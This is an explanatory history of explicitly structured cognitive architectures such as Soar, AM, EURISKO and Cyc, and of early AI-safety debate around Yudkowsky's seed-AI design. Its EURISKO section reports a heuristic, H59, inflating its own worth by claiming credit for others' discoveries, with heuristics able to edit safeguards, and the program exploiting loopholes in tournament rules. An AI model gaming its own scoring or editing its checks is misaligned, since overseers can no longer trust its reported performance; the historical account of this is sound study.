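# Explicitly structured cognitive architectures for general intelligence and their place in early AI safety thinking

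## What a cognitive architecture is and what makes its structure explicit

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of a mind or an AI system: its memories, its processes, the control that selects which process runs next, and the way these work together. From the 1980s to the 2010s, many people who hoped to build a generally intelligent machine expected to design its architecture piece by piece, choosing where it kept its goals, how it stored concepts and what steps it used to reason. The first online communities to discuss the risks of advanced AI grew up around such designs, and took from them the idea that a safe AI would need an internal structure that people could inspect and reason about. Developers instead built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training large neural networks on data, and much of what happens inside those networks remains hard to explain.

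The word "architecture" came to AI from buildings by way of computers. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Thoughts on Architecture*, defines a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind, natural or artificial. Knowledge and skills are the variable part, as furniture is in a house and as programs and data are on a computer. He puts the relation in a semi-formal equation:

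system = architecture + variations

Two household robots could share one architecture, with the same memory systems and decision cycle, while one holds knowledge about kitchens and the other about laundry. An ordinary computer also has memory, control, input and output, so the equation alone does not distinguish a mind from a laptop. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) reports a further condition from John Laird, one of the main developers of Soar, a rule-based architecture from the 1980s. Laird holds that a cognitive architecture must also change through development and use its knowledge efficiently on new tasks.

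Psychologists build these systems to model the human mind, so the systems' mistakes should match people's, while engineers mostly want a machine that works. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that there are around three hundred architectures and examined 84 of them. Only a small group were explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. Others dealt with attention, emotion or understanding music.

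Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn and act competently across most domains, unlike a chess program, which handles only one. The term spread through a book that Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AGI designer, edited with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that their working title around 2002 was "Real AI". He thought this was too controversial, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology.

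*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and notes that some people, including Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, have suggested that current commercial models already reach a kind of AGI. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as having the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score AI systems on ten abilities borrowed from human intelligence testing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with both getting zero for storing new long-term memories.

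These definitions all concern what a system can do and don't specify its internal structure, which Goertzel wanted to leave open. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he said that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the problem to one approach. He kept the AGI conferences, held annually from 2008, open to all approaches.

### A robot fetches a cup

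Of those approaches, symbolic AI and neural networks matter most here. Symbolic AI, also called good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), uses written rules to manipulate discrete, named symbols. A neural network is a system of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and training sets the weights.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup. The symbolic version of the robot has a working memory, which is a short list of the facts currently in use, and three production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory.

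- GO: if the goal is to fetch an object, the gripper is empty and the robot is not where the object is, then move to the object.
- GRASP: if the goal is to fetch an object, the gripper is empty and the robot is where the object is, then pick it up.
- DELIVER: if the goal is to fetch an object and the gripper holds that object, then take it to the user, release it and delete the goal.

The program compares the rules with working memory, fires the one that matches, updates the memory and starts again.

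| Cycle | Working memory | Rule that fires | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal: fetch cup; cup at: table; user at: sofa; robot at: door; gripper: empty | GO | robot at: table |
| 2 | goal: fetch cup; cup at: table; user at: sofa; robot at: table; gripper: empty | GRASP | gripper: cup |
| 3 | goal: fetch cup; user at: sofa; robot at: table; gripper: cup | DELIVER | user has the cup; no goal |

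An observer can explain why the robot moved in cycle 1 by pointing to the rule and the facts that matched it. The observer can also find faults before anyone switches the robot on. If the gripper already holds a book, no rule matches and the robot stands still. If the user is on the sofa drinking from the cup, GO and GRASP fire in turn and the robot takes the cup out of the user's hand, because no condition checks for people. A designer who notices this can add the missing condition in one line.

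The rules depend on another routine to examine the camera image and write "cup at: table" into working memory. If that routine mistakes a vase for a cup, the robot delivers a vase even though every rule works as written. The label "cup" shows what the designers meant, but it doesn't guarantee that the camera routine identifies cups correctly.

Now suppose the designers train a network instead. They record people steering the robot through many thousands of fetching tasks. The network's inputs are numbers that encode the camera image, the gripper's sensors and the words of the instruction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple function:

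output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and f might, for instance, replace negative totals with zero. The last layer of these units outputs a score for each possible motor command. At every training step, an algorithm compares the scores with the command the human operator gave and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and after enough steps the robot can fetch cups.

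An observer of this robot can read every weight and the output of every unit at every moment. At the table, the score for "close gripper" might be 0.91 and the score for "drive forward" 0.06. But none of these numbers is labeled "cup" or "goal", and it is not obvious that the network stores a goal at all. To learn what happens when the gripper already holds a book, or when the user is drinking, the observer has to run those cases or study the trained network until some pattern in its numbers makes sense. A system is opaque if its builders cannot say how its internal states lead to its outputs. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain such networks after training.

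Nobody had to describe a cup to the network, and with varied recordings it may cope with cups that are chipped, half hidden or badly lit. Kotseruba and Tsotsos find the same trade-off across the field. Symbolic architectures are good at planning and reasoning but poor at perception and at adapting to changing surroundings, and their initial knowledge base takes a great deal of work to build. Network-based architectures adapt better, but they must train before they do anything useful, may lose old knowledge as they learn new behaviour, and are less transparent because their knowledge is spread through the whole network. Most of the architectures in the survey were hybrids. Purely symbolic designs peaked between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s.

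### Three meanings of "explicit"

Explicit structure is internal organisation that designers chose and can describe, as opposed to organisation that training produced. People have used "explicit" for at least three different properties, and an argument for one does not necessarily apply to the others.

One is knowledge that people wrote by hand, such as the cup robot's three rules. A person decided each condition and typed it in.

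Another is a set of parts that people designed, whose contents the system learns. The cup robot's designers could keep the memory slots for goal, location and gripper, let a trained network fill in the location, and let the robot learn from experience which rule works best when several match. Much work on cognitive architectures is of this type. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) catalogues how ten older architectures run and learn. In ACT-R, a model of human cognition from John Anderson's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, the designers fixed a set of typed buffers that hold the current contents of the mind. Numbers that change with experience determine how quickly the system retrieves a memory and which applicable rule it uses. CLARION, a project led by Ron Sun, has a level of explicit rules and a level of learned action tendencies. It can extract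 rules from practised skills and train skills from rules. An observer of either system knows what each part is for, but may be unable to predict what the learned contents will do.

The third property is a theory of why the system works. Such a theory for the cup robot fits in a few lines. GO makes the conditions of GRASP true, and GRASP makes the conditions of DELIVER true. So the user gets the cup within three cycles if working memory is accurate, each movement succeeds and nobody moves the cup meanwhile. This theory covers untested cases and makes explicit the assumptions it depends on. Published source code alone does not provide such a theory. Rosenbloom observes that cognitive architectures rarely have a design document separate from the program, and that the program mixes the theory with details needed only to make it run. The boundary between the two is unclear even to specialists.

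A system can have any of these without the others. A programmer who adds rules by trial and error until a robot behaves can write ten thousand of them without a theory of why they work together. When a computer fits a straight line to data by least squares, nobody writes the slope by hand, but we know exactly which error it minimises. A robot with designed memory slots and trained contents may have neither hand-written knowledge nor a theory. The distinction matters later in the history because the argument that people must understand intelligence before they build it is mainly an argument for having a theory, while many objections to it concern hand-written knowledge.

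Explicit structure is different from symbolic structure. Sigma, Rosenbloom's architecture, passes numerical messages through a graph that represents probabilities, and its designers can describe both the graph and the cognitive layer they built on it. A program can also learn thousands of symbolic if-then rules that no person chose or has read, which makes it symbolic but not explicit. Labels such as "symbolic" and "hybrid" are also unreliable. Only 34 of the 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey had a label from their own developers, and the labels conflict. Choosing actions by probability counts as symbolic in Goertzel's CogPrime but as sub-symbolic in ACT-R. ACT-R's developers call it a hybrid and Soar's do not, although both architectures combine symbols with numerical processes.

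### Where the debate took place

Most of the early argument about these designs and their safety happened on mailing lists and blogs, and the participants often belonged to several of them.

The oldest was the Extropians list. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. *The Subculture*, a chapter of *The Genesis Book*, dates their Extropy Institute to 1990, and the institute opened the email list in 1991. Max More, one of the founders, wrote in a comment at Roots of Progress that the participants included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the central figure in the early discussion of AI risk. Yudkowsky's letter *Nanotechnology*, from November 1996, shows that he had subscribed by the age of seventeen. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularised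 the singularity, the prospect of superhuman intelligence transforming the world, and in September 1998 Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it with him on the list.

Yudkowsky then started his own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he used for how startling people find a future technology. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes AGI as the main subject and includes long arguments over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous.

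On 27 July of the same year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013.

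SL4 also drew people who were writing AGI software. In October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on Friendly AI on SL4, and that each was waiting to read more of the other's design. Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely and hoped at least to persuade Goertzel to design for one. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) recruited on SL4 for his own project. He described it as a seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI built to understand and repeatedly improve itself. That May he followed with *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (2002), a list meant to let designers compare their plans.

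Goertzel ran a separate AGI list for discussing such designs. He later said it started in 2004, but archived messages go back to 2002. The lists overlapped heavily. In June 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky over whether learning from rewards could make an AI safe, and sent his reply to SL4, the Extropians' chat list and the AGI list (Hibbard 2006).

Discussion soon moved to blogs. Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality written mainly by Hanson and Yudkowsky, began in November 2006. In late 2008 the two debated there at length about how suddenly AI might advance. *history of less wrong* recounts that in February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for LessWrong, a community blog that recruited some of its first users from SL4. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

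## Soar, EURISKO and Cyc: designs inherited from the 1980s

The designs debated on these lists drew on American projects from the 1980s. Soar was a fixed set of mechanisms meant to handle every task. EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, and Cyc was an attempt to write down common sense by hand.

### Soar

In his 1973 essay *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that the findings of experimental psychologists did not combine into a general theory. Psychologists took one phenomenon at a time and asked an either-or question about it, such as whether people search their memory item by item or all at once. Each answer came with its own small theory, and nobody had to reconcile these theories. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell proposed a single set of mechanisms to explain how people solve puzzles, remember words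 and press a button when a light comes on.

Newell argued that one mind does all of these things, so any mechanism that appears in one explanation must be available, unchanged, in the others. Having to use the same memory store to explain arithmetic, reading and typing leaves a theorist much less room to adjust than inventing a new store for each experiment, which makes it possible to fit almost any result. Newell offered Soar as one candidate and wanted other people to build rivals. Reusing one architecture for every task also seemed likely to save engineers work.

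John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar at Carnegie Mellon University from the early 1980s. They treated all goal-directed behaviour as search through a problem space, a set of possible states and the operators that lead from one to another. For example, an agent might have a tap, a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug, and need to end up with exactly one litre in the small jug. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses a version of this puzzle to explain Soar.

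Each decision cycle starts with input from the environment. Working memory now holds the goal and the fact that both jugs are empty. All production rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel, and this repeats until no new rule matches. Some rules add facts that follow from the state, such as that the small jug has room for three litres. Others propose operators, here "fill the small jug" and "fill the large jug", and further rules may add preferences among them. *Score* (2023) explains that rules can add to the description of the state in this phase, but only an operator can change it. Soar then reads the preferences, selects one operator, applies it and sends any resulting command to the outside world.

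In the jug puzzle, the agent has no preference between the two proposals, so Soar cannot select an operator and reaches an impasse. Fan and Lan list four kinds of impasse: a tie, a conflict between preferences, the rejection of every option, and a lack of options. Soar responds to each by opening a substate, a temporary workspace that holds a description of the impasse and a link to the original state. Resolving the impasse becomes a subgoal, and the same decision cycle runs inside the substate.

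Suppose the agent has rules for trying operators on an imagined copy of the jugs. If it fills the small jug first, it can pour the three litres into the large jug, fill the small jug again and pour until the large one is full. Two litres fit, which leaves one in the small jug, so the solution takes four operators. If it fills the large jug first, it needs at least six. The substate therefore returns a preference for filling the small jug, and Soar deletes the substate and continues.

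Soar also saves the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces which facts in the original state the preference depended on and makes them the rule's conditions. Here, the rule is to prefer filling the small jug if the goal is one litre in that jug, both jugs are empty and the agent could fill either. The next time the agent meets the same situation, the rule fires at once and no impasse occurs. Any mistake in the original deliberation carries over into the rule. For example, if the agent never considered whether the small jug leaked, the rule will have no condition about leaks.

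Unlike Soar, ACT-R fires only one rule at a time. Its rules can read only a few small buffers, whereas Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, as *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) points out.

Researchers have written more than a hundred systems in Soar, most of them for puzzles and other toy tasks. A few were much larger. In 1997, Soar programs flew simulated US military aircraft for 48 hours in a training exercise with active-duty personnel. The range of these systems is good evidence that one set of mechanisms can support very different tasks. It is weaker evidence for general intelligence, because people had to supply the knowledge for each task. Chunking helps an agent reach conclusions faster when it could already work them out, but it doesn't add knowledge of subjects that the agent's rules leave out.

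### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that could find new knowledge by itself. He had built a system of about a hundred cooperating subroutines that wrote a well-known AI program. The system worked perfectly but could do nothing else, because he had given each subroutine only the facts it needed for that job. As he told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, he concluded that a fixed target made the problem too easy, and he looked for a task without a fixed target.

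Lenat chose mathematical research. AM (Automated Mathematician), the program he wrote for his doctorate, was meant to develop new concepts guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a solution (Lenat, 1976, *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*). AM began with 115 concepts from set theory. Each was a frame, a named record with slots for such things as the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and a number for its worth.

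AM kept an agenda of tasks ranked by priority, with reasons attached to each. It took the top task and ran the relevant heuristics, which filled in slots, created concepts or added tasks. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. After about two hundred discoveries, it began producing concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to below 10%.

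Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, and he thought they no longer suited the program now that it was working on numbers. He therefore designed his next program, EURISKO, to treat heuristics as concepts too, so that heuristics could create and improve other heuristics.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) prints some of the program's frames. The one for "EnergyGun", a weapon in a war game, has a slot that classifies it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon. A slot named Worth records how useful energy guns are on a ship, and its value dropped from 500 to 100 as the program ran simulated battles. A separate slot, MyWorth, records how useful the frame has been to EURISKO as a piece of data. The slots have frames of their own. The frame for "IsA" lists "Examples" as its inverse, so when EURISKO records that an energy gun is a weapon, it also adds the energy gun to the examples of weapons.

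Heuristics were harder to represent. At first each had two slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of Lisp code. When EURISKO altered such a block, the result was nearly always useless. Over six years Lenat split the blocks into dozens of specialised slots. One held a quick test of whether a heuristic might be relevant, another held a more careful test, and others held the conjectures it should make or the tasks it should add. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small alterations began to produce heuristics that worked.

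Lenat traces what happened to one heuristic, H12. EURISKO had used it successfully many times, and a second heuristic recommended generalising any operator with such a record, so the task went on the agenda. When it came up, a third heuristic found that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy of H12 that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake: never replace AND with OR in a condition, never generalise a quick relevance test, never change the main connective in a slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each worked. The first and a variant of the second survived.

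A log that Lenat (1981) saved from a run on 20 March 1981 shows that most of EURISKO's alterations were ordinary. One heuristic, H1, was to look for narrower versions of anything that sometimes worked well but usually failed. During the run, EURISKO applied H1 to H1 itself and randomly picked which of its slots to change.

| Slot of H1 | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Short description | The words "Specialize action" removed |
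| Tasks to add | A reference to H1 now points to the first variant |
| Conjectures to make | A reference to H1 now points to the second variant |
| Message to the user | The number 13 becomes 9 |
| Quick relevance test | "Applications" becomes "direct applications" |
| Record of past applications | No meaningful alteration found |

Only the change to the relevance test affected when the heuristic would apply. EURISKO then queued tasks to look for uses of all five variants.

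Two episodes from EURISKO's runs became famous in later discussions of AI safety. In one, a new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000, and Lenat could not at first see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture. Heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat put a small part of the program where they could not change it. In another run, EURISKO created a heuristic that called for deleting every machine-written heuristic, and it was among the first to be deleted.

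EURISKO could revise its rules of thumb only within a framework that Lenat maintained. He had represented the control loop as frames so that the program could improve that too, but he reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs. Yudkowsky later treated EURISKO as the closest existing precedent for a self-improving AI.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known result came from a science-fiction war game, Traveller. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to about a hundred ships. Each ship has about fifty parameters, including armour, fuel, engines and weapons. The fighting involves little skill, so the better design usually wins.

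Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a plausible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had run their own mathematical model and reached a similar design. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version and compared the two. From the differences it proposed several rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them.

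After about 10,000 simulated battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The fleet included one tiny, agile ship because, in an earlier simulation, the last survivor of a beaten fleet had been a lifeboat that nothing could hit. Another ship was included only to destroy such lifeboats in an enemy fleet.

The tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend of 1981. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO's side lost about fifteen ships and the enemy lost five, leaving EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 and the enemy had one. Several opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could withdraw everything except the unhittable ship, repair the rest and start again, as often as he liked. His opponent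 did some calculations and surrendered.

The organisers banned repairs during battle and made other changes for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers published the final rules only a week or so beforehand, too late to evolve a fleet from scratch. But EURISKO had kept general heuristics from the year before, including one that favoured choices close to, but not at, an extreme. It produced a fleet of fast ships with no armour and won again. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

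Lenat estimated that the credit should go about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The program ran overnight, for 1,300 hours of computing time in all, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says EURISKO came up with all the innovative designs but would have wasted enormous amounts of time on flawed rules without him. The estimate covers the runs but not his earlier work, which included years spent devising the slots that made useful alterations likely and entering the game's concepts by hand.

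He was also frank about what EURISKO had found. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, which left enough crew to run the ship after the first hit. This is a loophole in the game's rules and has nothing to do with naval warfare. Another player came second in 1981 with a similar but less extreme fleet, which suggests that human players could have found the winning idea. The tournaments show that a program searching through explicit rules can exploit gaps the rules' designers missed, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a world that nobody has written down as rules.

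### What made AM and EURISKO work

Names like "Worth" and "Discovery" make a program sound intelligent. Drew McDermott warned about this in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an essay from 1976, the year Lenat finished AM. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding. He made the same complaint about semantic networks, which are graphs of named concepts joined by labelled links, because a link labelled "is a" means only what the program does with it.

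EURISKO's fleet designs pass this test fairly well. If someone renamed "EnergyGun" as G0034, its worth would still fall, because ships that carried it would still lose simulated battles. AM had no comparable external check. AM used its own heuristics to rate how interesting its concepts were, and a human mathematician had to recognise one of them as the primes.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was unclear. They used AM as their example because its techniques remained obscure despite its performance. Readers could not tell from the thesis which part of AM was responsible for the discoveries. This difficulty was common in those years. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls wondering whether an AI demonstration proved something or was a trivial,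 perhaps unwitting, cheat.

Lenat conceded many of the details. The thesis listed 243 heuristics, but he had often coded several of them as one block, so the program had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly.

Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. Their explanation also appears in Lenat's 1983 paper. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp. The definition of a set of sets, for example, tests whether something is a set and all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Because Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, short Lisp expressions often correspond to useful mathematical ideas, so small random edits produced such ideas surprisingly often. As AM's definitions grew from a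 couple of lines to half a page, the edits stopped working. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

This reply largely concedes the critics' point. Lenat had first credited AM's success to its heuristics, and he now gave much of the credit to the language in which he had written the concepts. But the reply also explained a poorly understood success with a claim that others could test: a discovery program needs a representation in which small changes to the text produce meaningful changes to the idea. EURISKO represented heuristics with many slots in an attempt to give them that property. In 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found two hundred of them interesting, but it devised no powerful heuristics specific to the subject. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, judged that AM had not fulfilled its early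 promise, though he credited Lenat with the unusual step of investigating why.

For decades, nobody but Lenat could examine the programs. He kept EURISKO's source code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, three months after Lenat died, a programmer used file names from his thesis to find the code in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected the files during Lenat's lifetime, according to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another programmer, seveno4, published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a modern reconstruction of the old Lisp system. White_Flame reports that the code needed almost no changes.

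EURISKO was a working program, and its saved log from 1981 matches the published account of its agenda, with numbered priorities, stated reasons and credit for the heuristic that proposed each task. The recovered code is not enough to determine how much of the Traveller victory was Lenat's, because he made his morning corrections by hand. In 2024 the forum post *EURISKO lives* reported that the people restoring EURISKO still planned to release the Traveller files. The copy of AM may not be quite the program that the thesis describes, because one of its files is much newer than the others, as white-flame notes in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

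### Cyc

Both programs made a burst of discoveries and then found little more, and Lenat had to type in concepts and heuristics again for each new subject. He concluded that a program needs a great deal of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much by itself. In 1984 he began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to supply that knowledge by hand.

The facts he wanted were those that no encyclopedia bothers to print. Lenat (1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc's staff wrote such facts as assertions in a formal language based on logic. In simplified notation, the one about eating is:

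eats(x, t) → awake(x, t)

Suppose Cyc contains the rule that if x eats at time t, then x is awake at time t, and the assertion that Fred ate at noon. Its inference engine, the program that derives conclusions from assertions, can substitute Fred for x and noon for t and conclude that Fred was awake at noon. It can also work backwards. To find out whether Fred was awake at noon, it looks for rules that conclude that someone is awake and tries to establish their conditions. A general method of logical proof is far too slow over millions of assertions, so Cyc has many specialised reasoning modules for common patterns and uses the general method only when those fail.

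Common sense is not consistent across all contexts. For example, vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single store that held both statements without qualification would be useless. Cyc's designers therefore divided it into microtheories, which are named contexts with their own assumptions. The first statement belongs to a microtheory about the real world and the second to one about a novel. A microtheory can inherit assertions from a more general one, so the rule that people must be awake to eat also applies to the novel's characters. The engine answers each question within a specified microtheory, which also reduces the number of assertions it has to search. The drawback is that somebody has to decide where each assertion holds.

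In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The company Cycorp took over the project at the end of 1994. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. The labour was within Lenat's upper estimate, but the number of assertions exceeded it, and they did not produce the result he expected.

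Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough hand-entered knowledge, it would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments, and people could stop entering knowledge by hand. More than thirty years into the project, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company still added knowledge about a new client by interviewing experts and going through documents.

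The same article describes a useful inference Cyc made when it was used to look for insider dealing at a financial firm. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years before. Cyc contained the assertion that people who sit together know each other, so it flagged a possible link between them. Nobody had written a rule about this firm, and an investigator could inspect every step. But the conclusion is only as good as that assertion, which has exceptions that someone would have to think of and enter.

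McDermott's question applies especially to Cyc. Cyc's symbol for "nose" gets its meaning only from the other assertions that mention noses, unless someone connects it to a camera or a body. When EURISKO lost a simulated battle, it could lower the worth it assigned to a weapon. Cyc had no comparable test for most of its assertions, so its staff had to find the errors themselves.

Lenat died in August 2023. In a sympathetic obituary, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus called him the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, and acknowledged that many people who know of Cyc consider it a failure. Liu agrees with them after extensive archival research, judging that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and may never do so, and that there is still no evidence it has general intelligence. He also blames Cycorp's secrecy for making matters worse, since outsiders had little chance to measure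 what the system could do. That secrecy makes it hard to say how good Cyc's reasoning was at its best. The prediction about learning from text still failed, because a system that had begun to read and experiment by itself would no longer have needed people to enter so much of its knowledge. Robin Hanson nevertheless defended the project in his debates with Yudkowsky, because he thought a large stock of knowledge would matter more than a clever architecture.

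## Yudkowsky's design for a self-improving AI, 2000–2002

Yudkowsky wanted to build a program that could improve itself much further than EURISKO had, and he thought hand-written stores of facts like Cyc's were the wrong material to build it from. He gave the fullest account of his design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), after four years of drafts.

Yudkowsky announced the first draft of *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) to the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. Max More had challenged the assumption that human-level AI would lead to AI far beyond that level. Yudkowsky tried to list the principles that would settle the question and ended up with a half-finished text of 210 kilobytes. Its table of contents already divided a mind into modules for particular subjects, a world-model that joined them, symbols, memory, self-awareness and goals.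 When a list member asked whether he had started building the AI, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that he first had to make sure there would be an internet capable of running it and programmers capable of coding it.

That November Yudkowsky told the list that he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite the code and its architecture. The more intelligent version then redesigns itself again, and so on, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology.

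In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced the next version with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The new theory also changed his plans. *The Plan to Singularity* had called for a whole AI industry, but according to a note added after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, a private team might be able to design a seed AI by itself. The institute's version of the theory was *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, or GISAI. His companion work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dealt with the AI's goals. In April 2002 Yudkowsky posted a draft of *Levels of Organization*, which he had written for Goertzel and Pennachin's collection on AGI. The book came out in 2007, and his chapter takes up more than a hundred pages.

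### Physics envy

Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers had spent most of fifty years hoping to find a simple principle behind intelligence, as physicists have often found a simple equation beneath a wide range of complicated phenomena. He called this hope physics envy. Some researchers thought the secret of intelligence was deduction, others that it was parallel processing or randomness, and each group expected everything else to follow from its principle. But we already know that an AI consists of ones and zeroes at the lowest level, and we can't work out from this how to arrange them, just as quantum electrodynamics is little help to someone who wants to build a bicycle.

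He expected intelligence to come from many specialised parts that depend on each other. The heart, for example, does not help a person run down prey directly. It supplies the other organs, and a person without one stops functioning altogether. Evolution tends to give everyone the complete set of such parts. Suppose a working eye needed five separate genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurred independently in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 would then have a complete eye:

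0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1/3125

Natural selection can build on a part only once nearly everyone has it. A gene for a better lens, for example, is of little use to someone who has no retina. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that AI researchers should focus more on the machinery all humans share than on what makes one person cleverer than another.

Yudkowsky thought physics envy also explained why researchers reused so few of each other's ideas. The popular tools, such as search trees, neural networks and semantic networks, all work without a larger system around them. Almost nobody built on EURISKO's self-modifying heuristics. Yudkowsky guessed this was because Lenat had not released the code and the system was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon.

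This is a good argument against expecting one simple algorithm to contain everything a mind does, but a weaker one for requiring people to design the parts, because evolution is a simple process and it produced a complicated brain without understanding it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a process without general intelligence could in theory improve itself until it became intelligent, as evolution had done. He found this disturbing because he could not see how to give such a system human moral concerns. Part of his case for a designed mind was therefore about safety, and that part would still matter if an undesigned mind turned out to be easier to build.

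### A table of sums

Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high-level ability directly, without the levels that produce it. He used addition as an example.

Imagine a research team that knows 21 and 16 make 37 but has no idea how a processor adds. The team decides to store every sum as a separate fact. For two 32-bit numbers it needs

2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

entries, or about eighteen billion billion. The processor stores none of them. In binary, 21 is 010101 and 16 is 010000. The processor adds each column from right to left, carries a one where necessary and gets 100101, which is 37. A column contains two bits and perhaps a carry, so there are only eight possible cases, and these are enough for every sum.

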